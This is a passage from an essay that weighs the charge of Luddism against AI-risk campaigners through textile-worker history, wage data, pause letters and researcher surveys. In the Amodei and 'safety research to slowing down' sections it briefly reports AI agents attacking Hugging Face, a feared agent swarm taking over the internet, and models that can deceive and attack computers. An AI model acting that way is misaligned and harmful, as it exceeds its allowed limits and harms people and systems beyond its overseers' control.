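The petition also said that the machines would not cause "a single additional piece of cloth to be sold". This was an exaggeration, but it contained a better argument. If a machine lets one man do the work of four, the trade must sell four times as much cloth to keep all four employed. *The Industrial Revolution* says there could be no hope of expansion in the woollen trade. That is too strong, since Yorkshire's output of broad cloth had grown by 58 percent between 1792 and 1805, but this was far less than the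 fourfold increase needed. Dressing was also only one of the costs of a coat, so even free dressing would not have sold many more coats.

Henry Brougham, an opposition MP, told the Commons that any check on machinery would be "as impolitic as it would be impracticable". But he accepted that people whom machines threw out of one trade could no longer find work in another, so he agreed with the croppers about what was happening to them and disagreed only about the remedy. Parliament would not protect their work in Yorkshire, and Brougham thought it very hard on them that the law also stopped them from emigrating to practise their trade abroad.

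### Weavers and knitters

Machines helped the hand-loom weavers before they hurt them. Spinning machines made yarn cheap in the 1780s, which increased demand for weavers, and their earnings rose in the 1790s to what historians call their golden age. In *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, Allen (2018) argues that these high earnings helped end it. A machine saves more money when the labour it replaces is expensive, so manufacturers could profit from crude early power looms that would have been unprofitable if weavers' earnings had stayed low. Allen writes that "poverty accompanied progress": as the looms spread, cloth prices fell and the weavers' skills lost their value.

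His evidence comes from John Lyons's doctoral dissertation on the Lancashire cotton industry. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning From Ricardo and Thompson*, add that cotton weavers' real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) failed to rise for decades, although cotton had become one of the largest industries in Britain. Power looms were only part of the cause, especially in the early years, when there were few of them. Plain cotton weaving was also quick to learn, and newcomers kept crowding into it. Power looms did most of their damage after the Lancashire Luddites attacked them in 1812.

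The weavers' history makes it hard to give a single answer to whether machines ruin workers. Weavers grew richer when machines took over spinning, the step before theirs, and in 1795 a weaver might have been quite enthusiastic about machinery. They became poor later, when power looms took over the weaving itself.

New machines had little to do with the stocking knitters' poverty. William Felkin, a historian of their trade, wrote that by about 1819 many earned 4 to 7 shillings a week for days of sixteen to eighteen hours. Thomas Large had been earning at least 10½ shillings in 1812, though he worked in silk, which probably paid better than cotton. In 1840 knitters regarded 4 shillings and sixpence as an average week's pay, when they could get work. Thompson blames "free competition" alone, since the knitters became poor without any new steam or water-powered machine. That may be too strong,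 because the trade also depended on fashion and foreign markets. But Parliament had refused the rules the knitters asked for, and they became about as poor as they had feared.

### Output and wages in the whole country

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared estimates of British output with the economic historian Charles Feinstein's index of real wages to test whether most workers were gaining while a few trades were ruined. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by only 12 percent, according to a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels' Pause* (2019). That wage growth is about 0.2 percent a year, which hardly any worker would have noticed. The profit rate doubled in the first half of the nineteenth century.

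Allen named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in the 1840s, just as the pause was ending. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. In a later survey, *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (2021), Allen dates the period of flat wages to 1770–1840 and finds that wage inequality grew during it. A cropper who was 25 in 1812 would have been over 50 before the average wage began its steady rise.

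The pause in wages also supported growth. In *Engels' pause*, Allen argues that the owners of capital saved much of their growing income and that their investment drove the economy forward. This is awkward for the Luddites' admirers, because higher wages in 1812 might have meant less investment and a later rise in pay, and for their critics, because on this account the growth that supposedly proved the Luddites foolish depended on their generation's low wages.

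*Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2022) used newer data and found that labour's share of national income changed little, which challenges the view that profits gained at labour's expense. The paper distinguished what a wage could buy from what it cost the employer, measured in the employer's own product. Suppose a weaver's wage buys either ten yards of the cloth he makes or ten loaves of bread. If the price of cloth then halves, the price of bread stays the same and his wage falls by a fifth, he can buy sixteen yards but only eight loaves, so his wage costs his employer more cloth but buys him less food.

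Crafts found that wages grew more slowly than output per worker when measured in the first way, by the goods workers consumed, but roughly kept pace when measured in the second way. He also thought that efficiency grew only modestly, which held back both wages and output. Crafts wrote in the working paper that economists who want a historical example of rapid automation badly reducing labour's share "must look elsewhere".

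In December 2025, Atkinson attacked the claim that British wages stagnated while productivity rose. That claim is roughly true of workers' purchasing power, even on Crafts's figures. Atkinson has a better case against the further claim that the machine owners kept the difference, since Crafts and Allen disagree about that. Neither of them can show whether the croppers were mistaken, because there were only 3,378 croppers, too few to noticeably change a national average such as Feinstein's index.

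### The threshing machine riots

The most careful test of whether a machine caused unrest concerns riots by farm labourers rather than Luddites. About 3,000 riots broke out in the English countryside between the summers of 1830 and 1832, according to Bruno Caprettini and Joachim Voth, quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019). Labourers burned farmhouses, sent threatening letters signed by a mythical "Captain Swing" and, above all, smashed threshing machines. Threshing by hand had been the main winter work in the countryside, and a machine driven by horses or water could do in weeks what had taken labourers months.

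Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used old advertisements, news accounts and agricultural surveys to work out where the machines were. Places with more machines had more riots and more unemployment. That could be a coincidence, because districts with large wheat farms might have had both more machines and angrier labourers for separate reasons.

To deal with this, Caprettini and Voth looked at how much of each parish had heavy soil. Heavy soil suits wheat, so farmers there had more use for threshing machines, and the labourers' discontent could not have affected the soil. If parishes with more heavy soil had more machines and also rioted more, the machines are a likely reason. Economists call a variable used like this an instrument. The method fails if heavy soil encouraged riots in some other way, perhaps by making farm work more seasonal. With that reservation,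 they concluded that the machines were an important cause of the unrest.

Machines were not the only cause of the riots. There was less rioting where labourers could find other jobs, and machines had a larger effect on rioting where enclosure, the conversion of common land into private property, had already made people poorer. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, saying that somebody will always throw a match but one still has to ask why the forest was dry.

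The finding about other jobs is the most useful one for judging the Luddites. Work in a nearby town seems to have made a good deal of difference to the rioters, which suggests that they were responding to a real loss of income. It should have mattered little if they had simply hated new devices. A riot can't show how large the loss was, and people sometimes riot over imaginary dangers, but this danger was probably real.

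### The Luddite fallacy

The "Luddite fallacy" is the belief that machines cause lasting mass unemployment. Economics Help's *The Luddite Fallacy* gives the standard reply. When automated looms make clothes cheaper, customers spend what they save on other things, and the industries that make those things hire people. Some workers lose their jobs for a time, but the long-run unemployment rate doesn't rise. In Project Syndicate's *King Ludd is Still Dead*, the economist Kenneth Rogoff judges that this prediction has largely come true, though possibly after "a long period of painful adjustment", and asks how much longer it will hold.

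The reply correctly describes the last two centuries, but the Luddites are odd people to name the fallacy after. They talked mostly about their own trades, and the petitioners of 1817 blamed the lack of other jobs on the depressed state of trade, which implies that jobs might return when trade recovered. The former cropper selling oranges in Leeds had found new work, as the theory predicts, and a count of the unemployed would have left him out. But he had lost his trade, and presumably much of his income.

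*What is Technological Unemployment* (Küsters and Schneider, 2025) found that economists had defined the term in different ways, so those who deny that it happens have not always been denying the same thing. Economists have also used the Luddite label against one another. Mokyr (2022) describes a lecture by Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, as taking a "downright 'neo-Luddite'" position on technology and long-term employment. David Friedberg's remark that the fear of AI destroying jobs is a "Luddite idea" has the same ambiguity as the economists' term. History supports him if he means total employment, but not if he means that people can stop worrying about their own trades.

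David Ricardo, the most influential economist of the Luddites' time, had believed that machinery helped workers, but in 1821 he conceded that workers' belief that it often harmed them was not mere prejudice. Acemoglu and Johnson think the textile industry was the likely reason he changed his mind. *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026), the MIT Stone Center's summary of their article, drops the "likely" and states that he changed his mind after witnessing the weavers' collapse first-hand, but the original wording is safer.

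Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation raises wages only when it comes with new tasks that make workers more productive, or with enough hiring in related industries, and when workers have the power to claim a share of the gains. Weavers in the 1790s benefited from such hiring, but their successors did not. The claim about power is harder to establish. If Crafts is right that labour's share of income hardly changed, British workers as a whole did not lose their share for lack of power. Acemoglu and Johnson write that AI may raise average productivity, but may also replace many workers and make the jobs of others worse. The MIT Stone Center adds that automation since 1980 has lowered real wages for the workers it affected. Both points concern the kind of loss the croppers suffered, and neither implies that AI will make society poorer.

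Thompson held that the machine-breakers judged the short-term effects of machines more realistically than the people who lectured them about progress. He refused to call a process progressive if it degraded an industry's workers for twenty or thirty years, even if the products became cheaper. In his preface, he granted that the Luddites' hostility to industry may have been backward-looking, but he objected to judging people only by whether later events justified them.

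He was right about the forecast, but he gives too little weight to the customers. Many of the people who bought cheap cloth were also poor, and a coat they could afford improved their lives. If every trade had been able to veto the machine that threatened it, most of the later rise in living standards could not have happened. That is a strong argument against what the croppers asked Parliament to do in 1817, but they could still have been right about what would happen to them. The argument also leaves room for a policy Parliament did not try, which was to allow the machines and support the people they displaced.

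This history has very little to do with Yudkowsky's warning, which is about extinction rather than wages. It is therefore a mistake to cite two centuries of rising wages against him, or the croppers' accurate forecast in his defense.

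## What the accused have built, praised and proposed

The croppers left little record of what they thought about inventions outside the cloth trade. The people critics have called Luddites over AI have started companies, given away fortunes and published at length, so their attitude to technology is easier to check. Someone who has spent decades building and funding new machines is not a Luddite in the general sense. A rocket engineer who wants to hold back AI could still be one in the selective sense, which requires only a wish to hold back one technology.

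### Musk, Hawking and Gates

Musk started SpaceX in 2002 and has led Tesla since 2008. In 2016 he co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, partly because he thought people would need a closer link to computers to keep up with AI. When he gave $10 million for AI safety research in January 2015, he said he wanted to "support research aimed at keeping AI beneficial for humanity", according to Stop Killer Robots, the campaign against autonomous weapons. In 2017 he told American state governors that AI was a rare case in which regulation should come before the harm, which implies that for most technologies he would rather wait.

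In March 2023 Musk signed the open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest projects. Fortune (2023) reported that other signers included the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter came out. The letter covered only systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, so xAI did not break its terms by training its first model, which was released that November and was weaker than GPT-4. But those terms suited a newcomer, since the leaders would have paused while xAI caught up.

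Musk may have wanted that, or he may have thought that powerful AI was coming anyway and that he should be involved in it. His conduct is consistent with both explanations, but not with wanting to be rid of AI. It also doesn't show whether AI is dangerous, because someone can understand rockets thoroughly and be wrong about superintelligence.

In December 2014, Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", his best-known remark on the subject. The interview was about the new speech system he relied on every day, which used a simple form of AI that had learned from his writing to predict his next word. In April 2016, three months after ITIF's award, he helped launch Breakthrough Starshot, a $100 million project to study sending tiny probes to Alpha Centauri. He and Musk both advised Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to its *Open Letter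 for Robust AI Research* (2015).

Hawking said in January 2016 that people were not going to stop or reverse progress, so they had to recognise its dangers and control them. He warned about nuclear war and genetically engineered viruses as well as AI, so a critic could still call him gloomy about technology in general. He died in 2018, before the first large campaign for a pause, and nobody can say whether he would have joined it.

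Russell and Tegmark counted Bill Gates among the people the award implicitly insulted. Gates co-founded Microsoft, pays for vaccines through his foundation and started TerraPower, which designs nuclear reactors. In January 2015 he said he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", but he did not want a pause. He told Reuters in April 2023 that asking one group to stop would not solve the problem. The next month he signed a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Neither the general nor the selective sense of "Luddite" fits his position on superintelligence, because he fears the technology but does not want to hold it back.

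Gates came closer to the original Luddites when he talked about jobs. In a 2017 interview he proposed taxing robots that replace workers, and said governments should be willing to slow the spread of automation somewhat while they worked out how to help the people affected. Some people had proposed a similar tax, on machine-finished cloth, before the riots of 1812.

### Russell, Yudkowsky and Soares

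Russell has spent his career building AI and teaching others to build it. In *Human Compatible* he estimated that using AI to give everyone on Earth the living standard of a rich country would raise world income by about $675 trillion a year, which has a present value of $13,500 trillion at a 5 percent discount rate. His research pursues a different way to design AI, in which machines are uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to ask questions and to let someone switch them off. He campaigns to ban only one existing application of AI, autonomous weapons.

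Yudkowsky and Soares want much more than a change of design. Yudkowsky at first wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, and in 2000 he co-founded an institute to bring it about, which Soares later ran. He changed his mind within a few years, when he concluded that a superintelligent machine would not be friendly unless somebody worked out how to make it so. He remained enthusiastic about other technologies. In his 2007 essay *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism*, he argued that if health and intelligence are good, medicine should increase them with no upper limit. He has since suggested using biotechnology to make people more intelligent so that they might solve the problem of controlling AI.

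In 2025 the two men published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use the Chernobyl disaster as an example of a process that gets away from its operators faster than they can react, not as a reason to give up nuclear power. They suggest that nobody should be allowed more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, a limit that many university departments could exceed. They would also outlaw research into more efficient ways of training AI. Yudkowsky had already written in *Time* in March 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke such restrictions. He added that he might exempt systems trained only on problems in biology, but would give up the exemption if it complicated matters.

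This is an extreme case of Luddism in the selective sense. A Nottinghamshire hosier could often save his frames by paying the agreed price, but an AI company could not satisfy Yudkowsky by treating its workers or customers better. He would restrict chips, and some research on them, because he thinks the result would otherwise kill everyone, not because he dislikes machines. He'd like the rest of technology to move faster.

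### What a delay would cost

C. P. Snow complained that comfortable people who resist industry leave the poor to suffer for it. Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* Atkinson had singled out, wrote about the harm done by delaying technology years before ITIF did. In 2002 he proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers.

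A year later, in *Astronomical Waste*, he weighed speed against safety. If humanity survives and settles other galaxies, its future could last billions of years, and a delay of ten million years would lose less than one percent of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. This assumes that future people count as much as people alive now. Bostrom pointed out that speed matters far more to someone who cares only about people alive now, since they would die during a long delay.

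He returned to that second view in a 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose the average person has 40 years left, but would have about 1,400 if superintelligence went well and kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy young adult. If *p* is the chance that superintelligence kills everybody, building it gives a life expectancy of (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 unless *p* exceeds about 97 percent.

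The 97 percent figure compares building superintelligence at once with never building it, which hardly anyone proposes. When Bostrom allowed for safety research to reduce the risk over time, the best course in many of his models was to move quickly until the system was nearly ready and then pause briefly. He also left out future generations, whose interests had decided the question in his 2003 paper, so neither paper gives his view with everything taken into account. Still, Bostrom, whom ITIF treated as a source of alarm, has set out a case for accepting terrible risks for the sake of speed, and few accelerationists would go as far.

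Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote *My techno-optimism* in November 2023 in response to a manifesto by Marc Andreessen. He agreed with Andreessen that technology had done enormous good and that delaying it is usually very harmful. He made an exception for AI because it could replace humans as the most capable species, and he put the chance of that ending in disaster at roughly 10 percent.

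Buterin's remedy was "d/acc", with the *d* standing mainly for defence. He wanted inventors to focus on technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. His reason was partly political. When attack is easy, people look to a powerful state to keep them safe, and he distrusts powerful states. Yet in a January 2025 follow-up, he considered a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment.

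In 2021 Buterin, a self-described techno-optimist, had also given the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars on paper. The institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, got much of its wealth from this gift.

### Amodei's two arguments

Dario Amodei has praised AI more highly than most people who want no limits on it. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of biological progress into five or ten. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave personal reasons for wanting such progress. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

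In the same essay he asked the industry to slow down. AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he feared that it could outrun anyone's ability to understand the results. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He proposed three steps:

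1. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this one at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law stood in the way.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get there first and because he believed safe AI was possible. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

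Amodei has also criticized people who are more worried than he is. In an essay of January 2026, quoted in thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he complained of "doomerism", meaning a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI that had led people to call for extreme actions without enough evidence. He noted in September that his own critics accuse him of doomerism too. A speed limit does hold back a technology, so he only just fits the selective sense of "Luddite", as would anyone who wants speed limits for cars.

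### Bill Joy and the wider distrust

Bill Joy fits the description of a general opponent of technology better than any of these people, but he also co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and wrote much of an influential version of the Unix operating system. In an April 2000 *Wired* essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, he argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in one respect, because an engineered virus or a self-copying machine can multiply, while a bomb goes off only once. He wanted "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous work in all three fields and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

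Joy had begun to worry after reading a passage by Ted Kaczynski. He called Kaczynski's murders criminally insane and then wrote, "He is clearly a Luddite, but simply saying this does not dismiss his argument." That is a good answer to anyone who uses "Luddite" as a refutation. Joy's proposal is harder to defend. Genetic engineering has since produced vaccines and treatments for inherited disease, and a broad ban in 2000 might have prevented some of them, though Joy would probably have tried to exempt medicine. He later worked as a venture capitalist investing in clean energy, so even he did not oppose invention in general.

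Some allies of the AI safety movement distrust technology more widely. Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the Pope's adviser on AI all signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Joe Allen, an editor on Bannon's programme, covers transhumanism, the attempt to improve human bodies and minds through technology, and has written a book against it. Yudkowsky, who also fears superintelligence, defended transhumanism in his 2007 essay.

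Other signers are hard to describe as enemies of technology. Richard Branson founded a spaceflight company and Steve Wozniak co-founded Apple. The Future of Life Institute also listed executives of AI companies and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In the press release, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called for "rapidly" developing powerful AI tools to cure diseases. The organisers chose which remarks to print, though, and presumably preferred signers who sounded friendly to science.

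### Four calls compared

The texts these people signed are the best evidence of what they want from AI. The condition in the table is what would have to happen before the restricted work could go ahead.

| Call | What it would stop | For how long | Condition | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, January 2015 | Nothing | No period | None | All AI research |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | No clear test for restarting | Existing products and other AI research |
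| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No fixed end | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support | AI short of superintelligence |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet | No period given | None given | All current work |

The first letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), called ending disease and poverty "not unfathomable" and asked for more research on making AI systems do what people want. Musk, Hawking, Russell, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares signed it. So did Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory and has since become the best-known sceptic about AI risk, and Jen-Hsun Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. Hardly anyone could have objected to the letter, so signing it is weak evidence of how worried someone was and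 no evidence that they wanted less AI.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The laboratories were to use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent experts would check that they followed them. The letter says that this is not "a pause on AI development in general". The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the pause would not affect systems already on the market.

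Two passages in the 2023 letter go further than the six-month pause it requested. One says that developers should build powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive. If a government enforced that rule, the pause could last for decades. The other asks whether people should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", a worry about work that a cropper would have understood. The signers compared their request to limits on human cloning, changes to inherited genes and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Most people accept limits of that kind, but somebody still has to show that large AI models belong on the list. None of the leading laboratories announced a pause in response.

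Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the one-sentence statement of 22 October 2025 on the day of its release. The statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and until the public strongly supports it. In the press release, which Hardin (2026) reproduces in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Tegmark says that experts "want to ban it", while Russell says that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

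Tegmark's description is better, because the statement uses the word "prohibition" and its requirement of public support would keep even a perfectly safe superintelligence illegal for as long as people disliked the idea. The statement also doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agreed. Its scope is narrow, however. The press release defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, and the organisers wanted to keep tools for medicine, energy and education.

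In *Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026), more than a thousand employees of frontier AI firms, including Amodei, asked the American government to back international work on technical and political ways to control how fast automated AI research advances. The statement says that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out, it does not ask for a stop or pause. It also does not say when the controls should be used.

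The letter's signers would use the ability to pace AI development in different ways. Zvi Mowshowitz collected their comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Another signer from OpenAI, who posts as @viemccoy, was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any permanent pause. Mowshowitz also reproduced a count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Many of those who hadn't signed may have been busy or cautious about signing things in public.

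### From safety research to slowing down

In 2015 Soares told ITIF's audience that nobody was asking people to stop doing AI, and Russell and Tegmark wrote that their movement did not aim to slow AI research. By 2025 Soares had demanded a worldwide halt in a book he co-wrote, and Russell and Tegmark supported a prohibition on superintelligence. In July 2026 Soares complained that *Pacing the Frontier* was "softpedaling". He wrote that the authorities would close a bridge at once if experts disagreed about it as they disagree about AI.

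The 2015 signatories included all three founders of DeepMind, an AI research company. That makes it unlikely that the signers had secretly wanted to stop AI all along, as Atkinson suggested in 2020 when he called the institute's letter-signers concern trolls.

A simpler explanation is that AI improved faster than the safety research did. Soares's institute had spent two decades on technical work. In January 2024 it announced that this work was extremely unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would try to persuade governments to halt AI instead. Amodei explains his own change similarly, although he is more hopeful about the research. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models of that time. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".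 Current models can deceive and can attack other computers, so researchers could now learn something from an extra year or two.

Other company heads took similar positions. After the Hugging Face attack, Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reported that Altman and Musk both endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, and that Musk said he had "been sounding the alarm on AI for a long time". By Berkowitz's count in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), the four biggest laboratories took nine hours to come out in favour of a slower pace. Musk gave up little by offering his support, and Mowshowitz had noticed in July that Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing from the employees'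 letter.

ITIF's definition of a Luddite is someone who seeks to hold back new technologies. This did not fit the winners of its award at the time, but it fits many of their allies now. ITIF could fairly say that it noticed early where the movement might go, since Atkinson warned in June 2015 of a backlash that could halt progress. But he blamed the risk of a backlash on frightening talk, while the people now asking for a slowdown mostly point to what AI systems have done.

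### Who gains from the rules

Several critics say that AI companies warn about AI because the warnings serve their own interests. Alexander distinguished three versions of this explanation. Richard Seymour put forward two of them in Jacobin, that the warnings are advertising and that they distract from present harms. The third, which Alexander called the most popular, is regulatory capture, in which the warnings lead to rules that only a few large, well-connected companies can satisfy.

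Amodei's September essay encouraged such suspicions because it appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took the essay for a marketing ploy for the sale, and that China's *Global Times* accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies". Quartz had read his January essay partly as a "positioning statement". From the left, Scott (2026) argued in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that two apparently opposed letters from the industry pointed toward the same future.

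Some of what Amodei wants would help his company. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports limits on the sale of advanced chips to China and measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training a rival model on the outputs of someone else's. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic says it has never asked for a ban on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant only to reassure companies that fear losing their place, but critics could easily cite the phrase as evidence of a commercial motive.

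In his October reply, Alexander named several worried experts who have nothing to sell. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for helping to invent modern AI, left Google in 2023 to warn about it. Alexander noted that LeCun, the only one of the three men who shared that award who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

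His evidence about Amodei is more telling. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in the technology industry, he took part in a long discussion with Yudkowsky about the danger of superintelligence, of which a transcript survives. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped the laboratories would cooperate. The adviser he hired that year proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Most of the September 2026 plan therefore dates from about nine years before the share sale that supposedly explains it.

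This refutes the idea that Amodei invented the danger to sell shares, but it is much weaker against the third version, about rules. Someone can sincerely fear a disaster and still prefer the remedy that suits his firm, perhaps without noticing. Outside audits cost roughly the same whether a company has ten customers or ten million, so they are a greater burden for small rivals. Alexander also argued that such plots would be "incredibly dumb", and a company about to sell shares does not usually tell buyers that its industry could cause a catastrophe, but companies do sometimes welcome regulation they can afford.

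A speed limit on AI development could help or hurt Anthropic, depending on how legislators write it. If every company has to slow down by the same amount, the leaders keep their lead, and Alberto counts only Anthropic and OpenAI as leaders. If the limit applies only to the most capable systems, everyone else can catch up while the leaders wait. Anthropic's position on a bill that lets its rivals catch up would be better evidence of which limit Amodei would accept than his past, which can't settle the question.

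## What surveys show about worry over AI and attitudes to technology

Musk and Yudkowsky welcome most new technology, but famous people are a poor guide to the views of others who share their fears about AI. Many ordinary people who worry about AI might also distrust vaccines, nuclear power and genetically modified food. If they did, Atkinson's "aid and comfort" complaint would be somewhat stronger.

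To find out whether fear of AI is part of a general attitude to technology, a pollster would have to ask the same people about AI and about other technologies, then compare each person's answers. Separate totals aren't enough, because they don't show whether the same people hold both views. If half of a country fears AI and half dislikes nuclear power, these could be the same people, and their fear of AI may then be part of a general attitude. They could also be opposite halves of the country, with nobody holding both views.

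### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers make technology for a living, so hardly any of them can be Luddites in the general sense. A survey of them can show whether people who work on AI and have high hopes for it also fear it, though it can't show how the public thinks.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, although the answers date from December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading conferences and journals. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

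In the survey's best-known question, respondents estimated how likely future AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the average was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. These estimates cover both extinction and futures in which humans survive but permanently lose power.

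*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an earlier wave of the survey, from October 2023. In it, 2,778 researchers answered questions about the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Of the respondents, 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 48 percent of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. About a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 0.33) therefore held both views.

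In the whole sample, 58 percent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. The optimists therefore made up more than half of this group (33 of the 58 percentage points). Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 percent chance. AI Impacts concluded that "high hopes and dire concerns are usually found together".

Someone can give disaster a 5 percent chance without wanting anything done about it, but the 2024 survey also has some evidence on what researchers want done. In that survey, 72 percent of respondents wanted more safety research. When asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34 percent chose a slower pace, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a faster one. Even if everyone who chose a slower pace also wanted more safety research, at least roughly 38 percent of researchers wanted the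 research without choosing a slower pace. They agree with what Soares asked for in 2015 and don't fit ITIF's definition of a Luddite.

The 34 percent who chose a slower pace come closer to being "Luddites" in the selective sense, though someone can feel more hopeful about slower progress without trying to impose it. The share choosing a "much slower" pace rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 9 percent in 2024.

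Researchers also agreed with part of ITIF's case. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked how much of people's concern about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, and 55 percent of respondents answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". Grace and colleagues also described Russell's worry that an advanced AI might give people exactly what they asked for and not what they wanted. Just over half of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. That is fairly close to Atkinson's view that the worry was premature, though most of the group gave disaster at least a 5 percent chance.

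A smaller and more recent survey had similar results. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech. Of the researchers, 48.5 percent expected AI to have a good long-run effect on humanity, but 63.7 percent thought it at least somewhat plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. These figures add up to 112 percent, so at least 12 percent of respondents must have held both views. With so few respondents, each percentage could easily be wrong by ten points even if Cybernews had chosen the researchers at random.

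### Who answers the researcher surveys

When nine out of ten people ignore a survey invitation, those who reply may not be typical. If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the 51 percent of respondents who gave disaster at least a 10 percent chance in 2024 would correspond to only about 34 percent of all the researchers AI Impacts invited.

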